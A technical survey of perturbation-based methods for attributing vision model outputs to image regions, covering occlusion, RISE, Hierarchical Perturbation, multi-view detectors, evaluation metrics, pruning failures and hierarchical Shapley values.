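# Hierarchical perturbation search for attributing the outputs of multi-view vision models to image regions

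## Attributing a model's output to parts of its input images

Hierarchical perturbation search finds the regions of one or more input images that influence a particular output of a vision model. It hides a large region of the input, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. If hiding a region changes the output, the search divides that region into smaller ones and tests each of them; otherwise, it discards the region. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) introduced the method under the name Hierarchical Perturbation and tested it on models that take one photograph at a time. Many models take several images at once, such as a car's object detector, which may receive six camera images together, and every extra camera adds regions to test.

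### Target scores and saliency maps

Attribution assigns each part of an input a score for its contribution to one particular output. That output, the target score, is a single number, such as a class probability, the confidence of one detected car or one component of a robot's action. It must be chosen first because the same part of an image can affect different outputs differently. In a classifier with a thousand classes, for example, the same patch of fur can raise the score for "dog" and lower the score for "cat". *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) formally defines an attribution method as one that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_N) and a chosen output S_c and returns N numbers, one for the contribution of each xᵢ to S_c.

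For images, N is large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 values (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*). A list of that length is too long to read easily, so researchers draw it as a heat map over the image, called a saliency map. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives an example in which a standard classifier reported a cow in a photograph that contained only sheep. The saliency map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep in the flock. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

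People guessed at that last step, which the map did not show. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) criticizes attribution methods in general for showing where in an image the model found evidence but not what it detected there. He reports that in tests with users, such maps were good enough to expose biases in simple cases but of little use in complex ones.

Forward and backward passes account for most of the computation in an attribution. A forward pass evaluates the model once, from input to output. A backward pass runs from output to input and computes gradients, i.e. how fast the output would change with each input value. Gradient methods need only one or a few of each pass, however many pixels the image has, but they require access to the model's internals. Occlusion replaces a region of the input with other content, called the baseline (e.g. flat grey or a blur), and measures the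 change in the target score. It needs only forward passes, but one for every region tested.

### Sliding a patch across the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier located the object in a photograph or relied only on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell steeply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the class probability depended most on the wheel, although the lettering on the bodywork produced the strongest response in the network's fifth layer, so a strong response inside the network was a poor guide to what the output depended on.

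Let f(x) be the target score of the original image x, and let x′ be the same image with one window filled in. The window starts in the top left corner and moves by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, until it reaches the bottom right corner. At each position, one forward pass gives f(x′), and the drop f(x) − f(x′) is that position's attribution score. The region raised the target score if the drop is positive and lowered it if the drop is negative. Where windows overlap, a pixel can take the average of the drops from all the windows that covered it.

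A window w pixels wide with stride s has (n − w)/s + 1 positions along a side of n pixels. A 16-pixel window with stride 8 has 27 positions along a side of 224 pixels, so the whole image needs 27 × 27 = 729 forward passes, plus one for the untouched image. Six camera images of this size need 4,374 passes, each of which runs the model on all six images. Real detectors often take larger images. *Bi-Level Routing and Sparse Spatial Attention based Multi-View BEV 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a detector with six camera images of 704 by 256 pixels each. The same window and stride would have 87 × 31 = 2,697 positions per image and 16,182 in all. A single sweep is enough to attribute every output of the model, since each forward pass returns all of them.

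The cost depends heavily on the size of the window. For images of 224 by 224 pixels and a stride of half the window, the formula gives:

| Window (pixels) | Stride | Passes, one image | Passes, six images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 36 | 216 |
| 32 | 16 | 169 | 1,014 |
| 16 | 8 | 729 | 4,374 |
| 8 | 4 | 3,025 | 18,150 |

Nobody can tell beforehand which window size to use. Ancona and colleagues covered the same photograph with grey squares of several sizes and got visibly different maps, and only the larger squares gave maps that concentrated on the main subject. They attribute this to the network's non-linearity, which makes the result depend on how much of the input one removes at a time. Suppose that either of a car's two visible wheels is enough for the class "car", so that the wheels are redundant. Covering one wheel at a time then barely lowers the class score, and the map marks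 both wheels as unimportant. A window wide enough to cover both greatly lowers the score, but it also assigns the same importance to everything beneath it, including the road between the wheels.

Running all four sizes takes 3,959 forward passes per image and leaves four maps with no rule for choosing among them. Cooper and colleagues likewise object to fixed windows because the scale of the important features is not known in advance, so finding a suitable size requires repeated trials. Hiding the 150,528 input values one at a time would be even worse, because it would take 150,528 forward passes and, for most photographs, a single pixel hardly changes the output.

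### Random masks

Petsiuk and colleagues did away with the sliding window. RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, dims many parts of the image at once in a random pattern, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The score of a pixel λ is the average target score over the masks that left it visible:

S(λ) = average of f(x ⊙ M) over all masks M with M(λ) = 1

Here M is a mask with the value 1 where the image stays and 0 where it goes dark, and ⊙ multiplies mask and image pixel by pixel. If the model's output tends to be high whenever a certain pixel survives, the pixel gets a high score. Running every possible mask is out of the question, so RISE draws N of them at random and computes

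S(λ) ≈ (1 / pN) · Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where p is the chance that a mask keeps a given pixel. The saliency map is thus a weighted sum of the masks, and the weight of each mask is the target score it produced. In practice the masks have soft edges and take values between 0 and 1; *Explaining by Removing* (2020) confirms that without this softening the formula is exactly the mean prediction with the pixel included.

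RISE starts each mask as a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keeps or removes each cell with equal probability. It enlarges the grid smoothly until a cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, then crops it to 224 by 224 pixels at a random offset, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time. Switching pixels on and off independently would vastly increase the number of possible masks. Slight changes scattered over many pixels can also greatly alter a network's output for reasons unrelated to the content of the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues chose by trial to use 4,000 masks for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. The larger number is about eleven times the 729 passes of the 16-pixel window.

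In return, RISE can detect regions that matter only in combination. Each mask hides about half the image, spread over many places, so some masks will cover both wheels of the car.

A map built from 32-pixel cells cannot outline a traffic light that is ten pixels wide. Smaller cells need more masks, because each cell has a smaller effect, which is harder to detect while the other cells are being masked at random. In the simplest case, where the effects of the cells are about equal and just add up, the number of masks needed for a given relative precision grows at least in proportion to the number of cells. A grid of 14 by 14 has four times as many cells as one of 7 by 7, so 4,000 masks become 16,000 or more. Six images on the original grid have 294 cells instead of 49 and, by the same reasoning, need six times as many masks. These are estimates, and the effects in real networks do not add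 up so neatly, but Cooper and colleagues also conclude that RISE requires a prohibitive amount of computation where the data demand a high-resolution map. On a consumer graphics card (an RTX 2060), they timed it at more than 23 seconds per photograph. Petsiuk and colleagues themselves called the method computationally heavy and left a better choice of masks to future work.

### Models that take several views

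A multi-view model takes several images together as its input, usually of the same scene or object, and combines these views into one output. The best-documented case is driving. *DETR3D* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that receives images from six cameras around a car and returns boxes in three-dimensional space. The detector uses object queries, which are lists of numbers that each represent a possible object. In each of six layers, the network turns every query into a point in space, projects the point into all the images using the known camera positions, collects the image features there, and averages them over the images in which the point is visible. Earlier detectors mostly processed each image separately and merged the boxes at the end.

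Other detectors use cross-attention for the same purpose. Each query computes a weight for every image feature and takes in the weighted sum. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein, 2023) studied SpatialDETR, whose queries attend to all six images at once. When an object spanned two cameras' fields of view, the model returned one detection, with attention on both images. In *FOMO-3D* (2026), a detector that also takes laser measurements, the queries attend to each camera separately and the network averages the results.

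Breast screening uses two X-ray views of each breast, one from above and one from the side. Lopez, Grassucci and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multi-View Hypercomplex Learning for Breast Cancer Screening* that a tumour is sometimes visible in only one of them. The simplest multi-view model averages two separate predictions. More elaborate models give each view its own branch of the network and join the branches before the last few layers. Lopez and colleagues cite earlier findings that such a network can come to favour one view during training and even perform worse than a single-view model. An attribution that covers both X-rays on a common scale is one way to detect a preference for one view.

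A robot policy, a model that turns camera images into motor commands, may combine images from a fixed camera overlooking the scene and another on the robot's wrist. The target score could be the command to close the gripper. A cup that fills the wrist image may occupy a few dozen pixels in the scene image, so no single window size suits both views.

The effect of hiding a region depends on where the model combines its views. If the model combines them late, for example by averaging two separate predictions, f = ½(g(v₁) + g(v₂)), hiding a region of view v₁ changes only the first term, so one can explain each view separately. If the model combines the images or their features early, before most of the computation, the effect of hiding a region in one view depends on the content of the other. The same is true of cross-attention, which combines the views at an intermediate stage.

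How a model combines its views also affects attribution. In *Multi-view Convolutional Neural Networks for 3D Shape Recognition*, Su, Maji and colleagues (2015) passed 12 views of an object through the same network and kept the largest value of each feature across the views. This method classified 89.9% of the test shapes correctly, compared with 88.6% when they added up separate scores for the views. However, if a patch hides the region that produced the largest value, the second-largest value, from another view, replaces it, and the drop in the model's output understates the region's importance.

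Zeiler and Fergus, Petsiuk and colleagues, and Cooper and colleagues ran their experiments on single images, so the pass counts given here for six cameras are calculated rather than measured. Beemelmanns and colleagues considered perturbation methods like these too slow for real-time use with several cameras, and compared only maps from attention and gradients.

### Scoring a saliency map

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model actually uses, regardless of what a person would expect it to use. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores for it that most later work has to report to be comparable. To compute the deletion score, one removes pixels in order of attributed importance, highest first, and plots the target score against the fraction removed. The deletion score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. If a probability of 0.9 falls to zero as soon as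 the first tenth of the pixels is gone, the area is about 0.09; if it declines in a straight line to the end, the area is 0.45. The insertion score starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, while a sliding window of 64 pixels with stride 8 scored 0.142 and 0.662. The window needed 441 forward passes by the formula above, and RISE used 8,000. Petsiuk and colleagues report only one window size, and a better choice might have narrowed the gap.

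*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which tests whether the highest point of the map falls on the object that people have labelled. Accuracy is the proportion of hits, calculated for each object category and then averaged. The original rules allowed a margin of 15 pixels around the object. Always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.5% on the VOC07 photographs, where objects tend to be large and central, and 27.7% on the more crowded COCO ones, so accuracies mean little without such a baseline. Maps also score higher when they agree with human labels, which a faithful map need not do.

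### From coarse regions to fine ones

As the table of window sizes shows, covering the images with large windows takes few forward passes and covering them with small ones takes many. Most of the small windows fall on sky or road and change nothing. A coarse-to-fine search therefore tests large regions first and subdivides only those whose occlusion changes the target score enough. Dropping a region, with everything inside it, is called pruning. In the best case, only one region matters at each level. For six images of 224 by 224 pixels, each cut into quarters, the first level then takes 24 forward passes and each further level takes 4, so the search reaches a region of 14 by 14 pixels after 36 passes. Testing all regions of that size one by one would take 1,536. The search must keep more regions open when the evidence is more widely spread, and because its path depends on the target score,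 a second detection in the same scene needs a second search. Pruning can also miss evidence that a full sweep would test. If hiding a region changes the score little, perhaps only because another camera shows the same object, the search never tests the smaller regions inside it.

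## Hierarchical Perturbation: splitting only the regions that matter

Cooper and colleagues posted Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe) in February 2021 and published it in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2022. Unlike the plain coarse-to-fine search described above, HiPe uses overlapping windows and a threshold for splitting regions that depends on the scores already found in the same image. These two choices account for much of its speed and several of its errors.

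### The algorithm step by step

HiPe takes an image x of h by w pixels and a function f that returns the target score. It builds a saliency map s the same size as x, with every pixel starting at zero.

1. Lay a grid of d by d cells over the image, where d = ⌈log₂(min(h, w))⌉, i.e. the logarithm of the shorter side, rounded up. For 224 by 224 pixels the logarithm is about 7.8, so d = 8 and each cell is 28 pixels wide.
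2. List all windows of 2 by 2 cells. Neighbouring windows are one cell apart and overlap by half, so there are (d − 1)² of them.
3. Keep a window only if the highest value of s inside it is at least min s + (max s − min s)/2. This threshold is the mid-range, the point halfway between the lowest and the highest value in the map. At the first level s is zero everywhere, so every window passes.
4. For each remaining window, replace its pixels with their mean to get x′, run the model, and add ReLU(f(x) − f(x′)) to s at every pixel of the window. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so only drops in the target score count.
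5. Double d and go back to step 2. Stop when d exceeds min(h, w)/4 or when no window passes the threshold.

HiPe uses no random numbers, so the same image and model always give the same map, which is not true of RISE.

Step 4 departs from the formula in the paper, which is

s = s + ReLU(f(x) − f(x′)) ∘ |M − 1|

where ∘ multiplies two arrays element by element. Cooper and colleagues define a mask as 1 inside the hidden window and 0 elsewhere. |M − 1| is then 1 everywhere except in the hidden window, and the formula, read literally, adds the drop to all the pixels that stayed visible. Within one level, this would produce a constant minus the intended map, and the search would go on to split the least important regions. The published maps highlight the right objects, so the software presumably marks hidden pixels with 0 instead of 1, which makes the formula correct.

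The stopping rule has a similar problem. The paper gives the smallest window as 4 by 4 pixels, but if d is at most min(h, w)/4, a cell is at least 4 pixels wide and a window at least 8. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grid has d = 32, because 64 is more than 224/4 = 56, and its windows are 14 pixels wide. The stated minimum would be right for an image of 256 by 256 pixels if the software compared d with the limit before doubling d, which would add one more level. On the 224-pixel image, that extra level would have 63 × 63 = 3,969 windows before pruning. The counts below follow the rule as printed.

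The second stopping condition, that no window passes, can never be met, because the mid-range is never higher than the map's maximum and at least one window always contains that maximum. HiPe therefore always continues to the finest grid, even if hiding any region changes the target score by only a thousandth. The resulting map can look as detailed as one based on large drops, so a user also needs to check the size of the drops.

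The grid has the same number of cells in both directions, which suits roughly square images. Cooper and colleagues say that more elongated images would need an adjustment. For a 704 by 256 pixel image from a driving camera, the unadjusted rule gives first-level windows of 176 by 64 pixels, wide enough to cover a car and much of its surroundings.

### Counting the forward passes

The search has three levels for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives the number of forward passes at each level in three cases, excluding the single pass on the untouched image.

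| Grid | Window (pixels) | No pruning | A fifth of the windows survive | One small object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 56 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 16 × 16 | 28 | 225 | 45 | 33 |
| 32 × 32 | 14 | 961 | 192 | 37 |
| Total | | 1,235 | 286 | 119 |

The last column shows an ideal case, in which a traffic light lies inside a single cell of the 16 by 16 grid, well away from the edge of the image. Hiding the light lowers the target score by 0.6, and hiding anything else has no effect. At the first level, four overlapping windows cover the light and each adds 0.6 to the cells it covers, so the cell that contains the light reaches 2.4. The four cells that share a side with it lie in two of those windows and reach 1.2, and the four cells at its corners reach 0.6. The threshold is half of 2.4, or 1.2. Of the 225 windows at the second level, 33 overlap a cell that reaches this value. Repeating the calculation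 leaves 37 of the 961 windows at the third level.

Without pruning, HiPe takes 1,235 passes over all three levels, more than the 961 needed to slide a 14-pixel window across the image with a stride of 7. HiPe matches that simple sweep if it discards about 23% of the windows at the last two levels. If evidence fills most of the image, HiPe may save no passes, and nobody can tell in advance how many a given image will need.

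The windows within one level do not depend on each other, so a graphics card can process them in batches. The levels have to run in order because the scores from each level determine which windows are tested in the next.

### Accuracy and speed on photographs

Cooper and colleagues tested HiPe with ResNet50, a convolutional network, on the COCO and VOC photographs. They compared it with RISE, Extremal Perturbation and several gradient-based methods. *Understanding deep networks via extremal perturbations and smooth masks* introduced Extremal Perturbation, which uses gradient descent to find a mask of a given size that changes the target score as much as possible. Grad-CAM, the most widely known of the gradient-based methods, needs one forward and one backward pass.

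| Method | Pointing game, % (COCO / VOC) | Insertion (COCO / VOC) | Deletion (COCO / VOC) | Seconds per image (COCO / VOC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPe | 54.6 / 85.6 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| RISE | 55.6 / 88.9 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 25.87 / 23.61 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 55.7 / 86.3 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 53.4 / 53.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 57.3 / 90.4 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

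HiPe has the best insertion score on COCO and, to two decimals, ties with Grad-CAM for the best on VOC. On deletion, where lower is better, it does worse than RISE and Grad-CAM, ranking seventh of the nine methods compared on COCO and sixth on VOC. Both scores come from 1,000 randomly chosen samples, and the paper gives no standard errors, so a lead of 0.01 on insertion means little.

Cooper and colleagues attribute RISE's lower insertion score to the randomness of its masks, but this does not explain why RISE does better on deletion. HiPe may do worse there because it concentrates on the strongest region and ranks weaker or redundant evidence low, so the deletion test removes that evidence late and the class probability stays up until then. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the choice of baseline could also matter. Cooper and colleagues also expected perturbation methods to do well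 on insertion because the test alters the input in a similar way.

In the pointing game, HiPe scores lowest of the four methods in the table on both full datasets, though it trails RISE by only one point on COCO. On the harder images that earlier researchers had singled out, it scores 49.6% on COCO and 75.1% on VOC, ahead of Extremal Perturbation at 46.9% and 73.4%. The paper has no figure for RISE on those images. The accuracies of the other methods come from earlier publications, so small gaps may reflect differences in how each group ran the test.

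The difference in speed is much larger. HiPe is 25 to 28 times as fast as RISE and about 56 times as fast as Extremal Perturbation, but about 30 times slower than Grad-CAM. Cooper and colleagues measured these times themselves on 1,000 random samples, using the other methods' default settings. If a forward pass took equally long in both methods and RISE ran its usual 8,000 masks, HiPe's times would correspond to about 290 passes on COCO and 320 on VOC, close to the 286 in the table of passes. This check is rough because the two programs may batch their passes differently.

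RISE would be faster with fewer masks, but its map would be noisier. The paper does not compare the two methods at an equal number of passes, so it is unclear how much of HiPe's advantage would remain against RISE with, say, 300 masks. Grad-CAM, which requires access to the model's internals, was faster and more accurate on most of these measures. HiPe is therefore most useful when only the model's inputs and outputs are accessible, or when the map must show finer detail than a gradient method can provide.

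Cooper and colleagues mainly object to the settings that rival methods require. RISE needs a mask resolution and a number of masks, and for Extremal Perturbation they list a learning rate, a number of iterations, and amounts of blur and jitter. The paper that introduced Extremal Perturbation claims to have removed all tunable settings from the optimization problem. Both can be right if the claim refers to the weights that balance the terms being optimized and the list refers to how the optimization is run. HiPe also has settings, such as the first grid, the threshold rule and the baseline, but it uses the same ones for every image.

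Smaller tests in the paper illustrate what HiPe can do but don't measure how often it succeeds. In one photograph, HiPe and Grad-CAM located a fork that RISE and Extremal Perturbation missed, probably because it was small, but the photograph was chosen to show how much the methods can differ. A test on handwritten digits, with a separate map for each of the ten classes, shows that HiPe's maps depend on the chosen target score. In an image of a zero, the map for "zero" covered the whole ring, while the map for "nine" picked out the upper curve and the map for "six" picked out the left side.

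The third test used artificial data of 256 by 256 values with a bright spot, 4 or 32 pixels across, in the centre. A sum of all the values replaced the neural network. HiPe outlined the spot better than RISE at both sizes, and with far fewer masks. The test must have used a different baseline, because replacing a window with its own mean leaves the sum unchanged. However, each region contributes the same amount to a sum whatever the others contain, so the interactions that cause pruning to fail cannot occur. The test therefore shows that HiPe adapts to the size of a feature, but it cannot reveal those failures.

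### How pruning fails within one image

Pruning relies on the assumption that hiding a large region changes the target score whenever something inside it matters. This assumption can fail in several ways.

The simplest is redundancy, as with the two wheels of the car. Suppose the probability of "car" is 0.9 with at least one wheel visible and 0.2 with neither. The wheels are 120 pixels apart, so no 56-pixel window covers both, and hiding only one doesn't change the probability. If hiding a patch of road lowers the probability by 0.03, that patch has the highest score in the map, and HiPe uses the remaining passes on it. The wheels don't appear in the map, even though hiding both would lower the probability by 0.7.

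If the wheels are close enough for one first-level window to cover both, HiPe finds the drop of 0.7 but cannot locate its source. The 28-pixel windows at the next level hide one wheel at a time and add nothing to the map, which therefore shows only a coarse block.

Regions can also be partly redundant. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that HiPe cannot detect when hiding two objects together, such as a microwave and an oven, has a larger effect than the sum of hiding each alone. Suppose that the probability of "kitchen" is 0.9 and falls to 0.86 without the microwave, to 0.85 without the oven, and to 0.3 without both. The separate drops are 0.04 and 0.05, but the joint drop is 0.6. If hiding a refrigerator lowered the probability by 0.2, that would be enough to keep both appliances below the threshold. RISE can detect the joint effect because about a quarter of its masks hide both objects.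 Adding pairs of windows to HiPe would take a lot of computation, since the 49 windows of the first level alone form 1,176 pairs, almost as many as the windows in the whole search without pruning.

If the model instead needs both objects, hiding either one lowers the score by the full amount. HiPe therefore finds both, but it credits each with the whole drop.

Positive and negative evidence can cancel out inside a large window. Suppose the faces of a distant dog and cat fall inside the same 28-pixel cell, and the target is "dog". Hiding the dog's face lowers the score by 0.4, while hiding the cat's face raises it by 0.35. If these effects add up, each of the four first-level windows over the faces produces a drop of 0.05, and the cell gets a total of 0.2. A dog lead elsewhere in the picture with a drop of 0.2 gets 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which puts the threshold at 0.4. HiPe then examines the lead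 more closely and discards the dog's face, although the face has twice the effect.

The overlap between windows partly protects against cancellation. If the cat's face is in the cell next to the dog's, two of the four windows over the dog leave the cat visible. The dog's cell then gets 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.9 and is kept. Cancellation is therefore mainly a risk when the two features are closer together than the width of a first-level cell. The cat does not appear in the map in either case, because ReLU discards every increase in the target score.

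One strong region can also raise the threshold above the scores of all the others. In the traffic light example, a drop of 0.6 in each of four windows gave a score of 2.4 and a threshold of 1.2. A pedestrian with a drop of 0.25 in each window would score only 1.0, so HiPe would not examine it further. When the lowest value in the map is zero, this happens to any region whose total is less than half the highest. HiPe keeps the scores from earlier levels, so the pedestrian still appears as a faint, blurred patch. This failure is milder than the one caused by redundancy, as long as the reader does not take the blur to mean that the model used the pedestrian only vaguely.

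Spread-out evidence is at a further disadvantage. Suppose a stretch of brickwork produces drops of 0.35 under the large windows but only 0.1 under the smaller ones, because plenty of brickwork stays visible. Its score of 1.4 passes the first threshold. After the second level, its score is 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8, while the traffic light's score has doubled to 4.8 and the threshold has risen to 2.4, so HiPe stops splitting the brickwork.

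These last two failures and much of HiPe's speed have the same cause. Cooper and colleagues chose the mid-range because a single extreme value moves it so much, which lets the search narrow quickly to a small region. Using the mean of the map as the threshold gave similar results on their artificial data but needed more passes. The mean would be the more cautious choice when an image may contain several pieces of evidence of unequal strength. It would not help with redundant regions, because a drop of zero is below any useful threshold.

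The formula also underweights evidence near the edges of the image, which the paper does not discuss. HiPe adds up the drops from overlapping windows instead of averaging them. Four windows cover an interior cell, but only two cover an edge cell and one covers a corner cell. A feature with a drop of 0.6 therefore scores 2.4 in the middle of the image and 0.6 in the corner, where the threshold of 1.2 excludes it. Dividing each score by the number of windows tested over that cell would correct this. The values in the finished map are sums over several windows and levels, not drops in the target score, so they can rank regions but do not measure how much probability each region accounts for.

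### Later uses and tests

Two studies by groups that included HiPe's developers applied the method to microscope images in 2022. In *Lymphocyte Classification from Hoechst Stained Slides with Deep Learning*, Cooper, Um and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognize a type of immune cell from a cheap dye that stains only DNA. To find out which features the network used, they compared HiPe's maps with those from fixed windows of one and two pixels. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, so hiding every pixel in turn takes 4,096 passes, while HiPe by its printed rule needs at most 25 + 121 = 146. The most important regions were small and lay inside the cell nuclei. The outer edges of the cells did not stand out, and the team concluded that the network had not learned to use the cell's size or outline.

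That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a cell's outline is highly redundant. If a small window hides part of it, the rest still shows the cell's size and roundness. A second experiment gives better support: the network performed much worse after being retrained on images at half the magnification, which preserved shapes and relative sizes but blurred fine detail.

Mohammadi, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised learning and interpretability for endometrial whole slide image diagnosis*, used HiPe on scans of tissue from the lining of the womb. These scans can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, so the model processes them in patches of 256 by 256. They changed the search to handle all three diagnostic classes at once. Their threshold selects regions where the class scores are close, so the search is finest where the model is least certain which class predominates.

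On 129 malignant slides that the model had classified correctly, the resulting maps covered 52% of the area that pathologists had marked by hand as malignant, and 72% of the highlighted area lay within those markings. These figures measure agreement with the pathologists, whose outlines were coarser than the maps, and not faithfulness to the model. The maps also showed that the model treated epithelium, the tissue in which this cancer arises, as evidence of malignancy even in benign slides. Highlighting epithelium outside the marked areas counts as an error in this comparison, but it may well reflect what the model does.

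HiPe's first author, Jessica Cooper, later applied the idea to text, publishing as Jessica Rumbelow. *PIZZA* (Rumbelow, 2024) announced an open-source library for attributing a language model's answer to parts of the prompt. Its developers use hierarchical perturbation for long prompts in which only a few words matter. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes a separate hierarchical search over passages of text. It reports a speed-up of more than 300 times over removing each passage in turn, but it also used stored intermediate results and a smaller stand-in model, so this figure does not show how much the hierarchy alone saves on text, let alone on images.

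Independent benchmarks of image attribution have tended to test HiPe's competitors rather than HiPe itself. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) includes a test in which parts of the input are disconnected from the output, so any attribution to them must be wrong. Sliding-window occlusion did well because hiding a disconnected part cannot change the output. HiPe should share this advantage because it also measures the drop in output when part of the image is hidden. In another test, RISE located the relevant part of the image poorly under all conditions, which casts some doubt on its use as a baseline for HiPe.

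*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares attribution methods on convolutional networks and on vision transformers, the architecture behind many current vision models. Its perturbation methods are RISE, sliding-window occlusion and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the image, but it does not include HiPe. The main evidence for HiPe's accuracy still appears to be the scores from 2021 and 2022, which its own authors measured on a single convolutional network. In principle the search works on any model, since it needs only inputs and outputs, but on a transformer it may prune a different share of windows and so run at a different speed. Cooper and colleagues also suggested using HiPe for self-driving cars that combine video with other sensors, but they did not test it.

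## Shapley values on a tree of image regions

HiPe hides one region at a time and leaves the rest of the image visible, so it misses both of a car's wheels when the model needs only one of them to recognize the car. Shapley values avoid this error by measuring a region's effect in every combination with the other regions. A photograph has too many pixels for that, so researchers group the pixels into a tree of regions and compare only a few regions at a time.

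### Sharing credit between regions

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. In an image cut into n regions, the regions are the players. The payoff v(C) is the target score when only the regions in the set C are visible and the baseline fills the rest. The Shapley value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

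where the sum runs over all sets C that do not contain i, and |C| is the number of regions in C. The second bracket is the rise in the target score when region i joins C. The first is the probability that exactly the regions in C come before i if one uncovers all the regions in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average rise in the target score at the moment region i appears.

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022) point out in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* that Shapley values are the only way to divide the score that has all of the following properties. The values add up to the difference between the scores of the full image and the fully hidden one. A region that never changes the score gets zero, and two regions with the same effect in every combination get equal values. If the target score is a weighted average of two other scores, its values are the same weighted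 average of theirs.

For two regions, a region's Shapley value is the average of the drop in the model's output when only that region is hidden and the rise when only that region is visible. The table shows this calculation for three cases: the car, whose probability is 0.9 with at least one wheel visible and 0.2 with neither; a model that needs two objects together; and the microwave and oven from the kitchen example.

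| Two regions | Drop when only this one is hidden | Rise when only this one is visible | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels, either is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.35 and 0.35 |
| Two objects, both needed | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 and 0 | 0.35 and 0.35 |
| Microwave and oven | 0.04 and 0.05 | 0.55 and 0.56 | 0.295 and 0.305 |

Hiding one region at a time gives only the first column of numbers. They add up to 0 for the wheels and 1.4 for the two objects, although hiding everything lowers the score by 0.7 in both cases. The Shapley values add up to 0.7 each time, but they are identical in the first two rows. A reader can therefore tell whether the model needs both regions or only one from the two separate measurements, but not from the Shapley values.

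For n regions, occlusion takes n + 1 forward passes and the Shapley values take 2ⁿ, one for every set of visible regions. If the regions are six whole cameras, the Shapley values take only 64 passes, but if they are the 49 cells of a 7 by 7 grid, they take more than 500 trillion. If each pixel of a 10 by 10 image is a region, the calculation would take tens of trillions of years with a model that runs in a nanosecond.

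### Exact games on four quadrants

Teneggi and colleagues replace the one enormous game with many small ones. Their method, h-Shap, which they first posted in 2021, works as follows.

1. Cut the image into four quadrants and run the model on all 16 combinations of visible and hidden quadrants. The average of the training images fills the hidden parts.
2. Compute the exact Shapley value of each quadrant from the 16 scores.
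3. Discard every quadrant whose value does not exceed a tolerance τ.
4. Cut each remaining quadrant into four and repeat, with everything outside that quadrant hidden. Stop at a minimum region size of s pixels.

The finished map gives the same score to every pixel in the regions that remain at the end and zero to all other pixels, so it shows which regions matter but does not rank them.

The tolerance can be a fixed number, such as zero, or a percentile of all the values at the same level of the tree. A percentile tolerance removes weak, noisy regions and saves passes. But the highest value always reaches it, so the search continues to the smallest regions even if all the values are noise. HiPe's mid-range threshold has the same weakness.

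If each split creates g children and k of the smallest regions are relevant, h-Shap needs at most 2^g · k · log_g(n) evaluations for n pixels, because each relevant region lies at the end of a path of at most log_g(n) splits. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has n = 4¹⁰. With g = 4 and k = 5, the bound is 16 × 5 × 10 = 800 forward passes, whereas splitting every node of the full tree would take about 5.6 million. The actual worst case is 720, because all five paths share the first split and at least two share the second. Teneggi and colleagues also give a formula for the expected number of visited nodes when relevant pixels are scattered at random. With an average of five relevant pixels, this comes to about 690 passes for this image.

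Both the bound and the accuracy of the map depend on the assumption that the output is positive as soon as any one relevant piece is visible. A blood smear, for example, counts as infected if it contains a single infected cell. Under this assumption, each of k relevant pieces has a Shapley value of exactly 1/k, and h-Shap reproduces these values if it continues down to single pixels. If it stops at regions of s pixels, the cosine similarity between its map and the exact one (where 1 means they have the same pattern) is only guaranteed to be at least 1/√s, or 0.125 for regions of 8 by 8 pixels. The guarantee is stronger if relevant pixels fill much of the image.

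The assumption fails when the regions are smaller than the object. On a malaria image, h-Shap still marked the infected cell when its smallest regions were somewhat smaller than the cell. The map failed when they were 5 by 5 pixels, because a patch of that size does not show enough of the cell for the model to recognize it.

h-Shap can work for the first few divisions and then fail because it shows the model parts of only one region at a time. Suppose the model detects the cell only when at least half of it is visible. When h-Shap divides the cell into quarters, no quarter is enough by itself, but any two are, so all four get positive values. At the next level, h-Shap shows only parts of a single quarter. None of the 16 combinations includes half the cell, so all the values are zero and the search ends. Teneggi and colleagues suggest catching such failures by checking the map at a series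 of decreasing region sizes.

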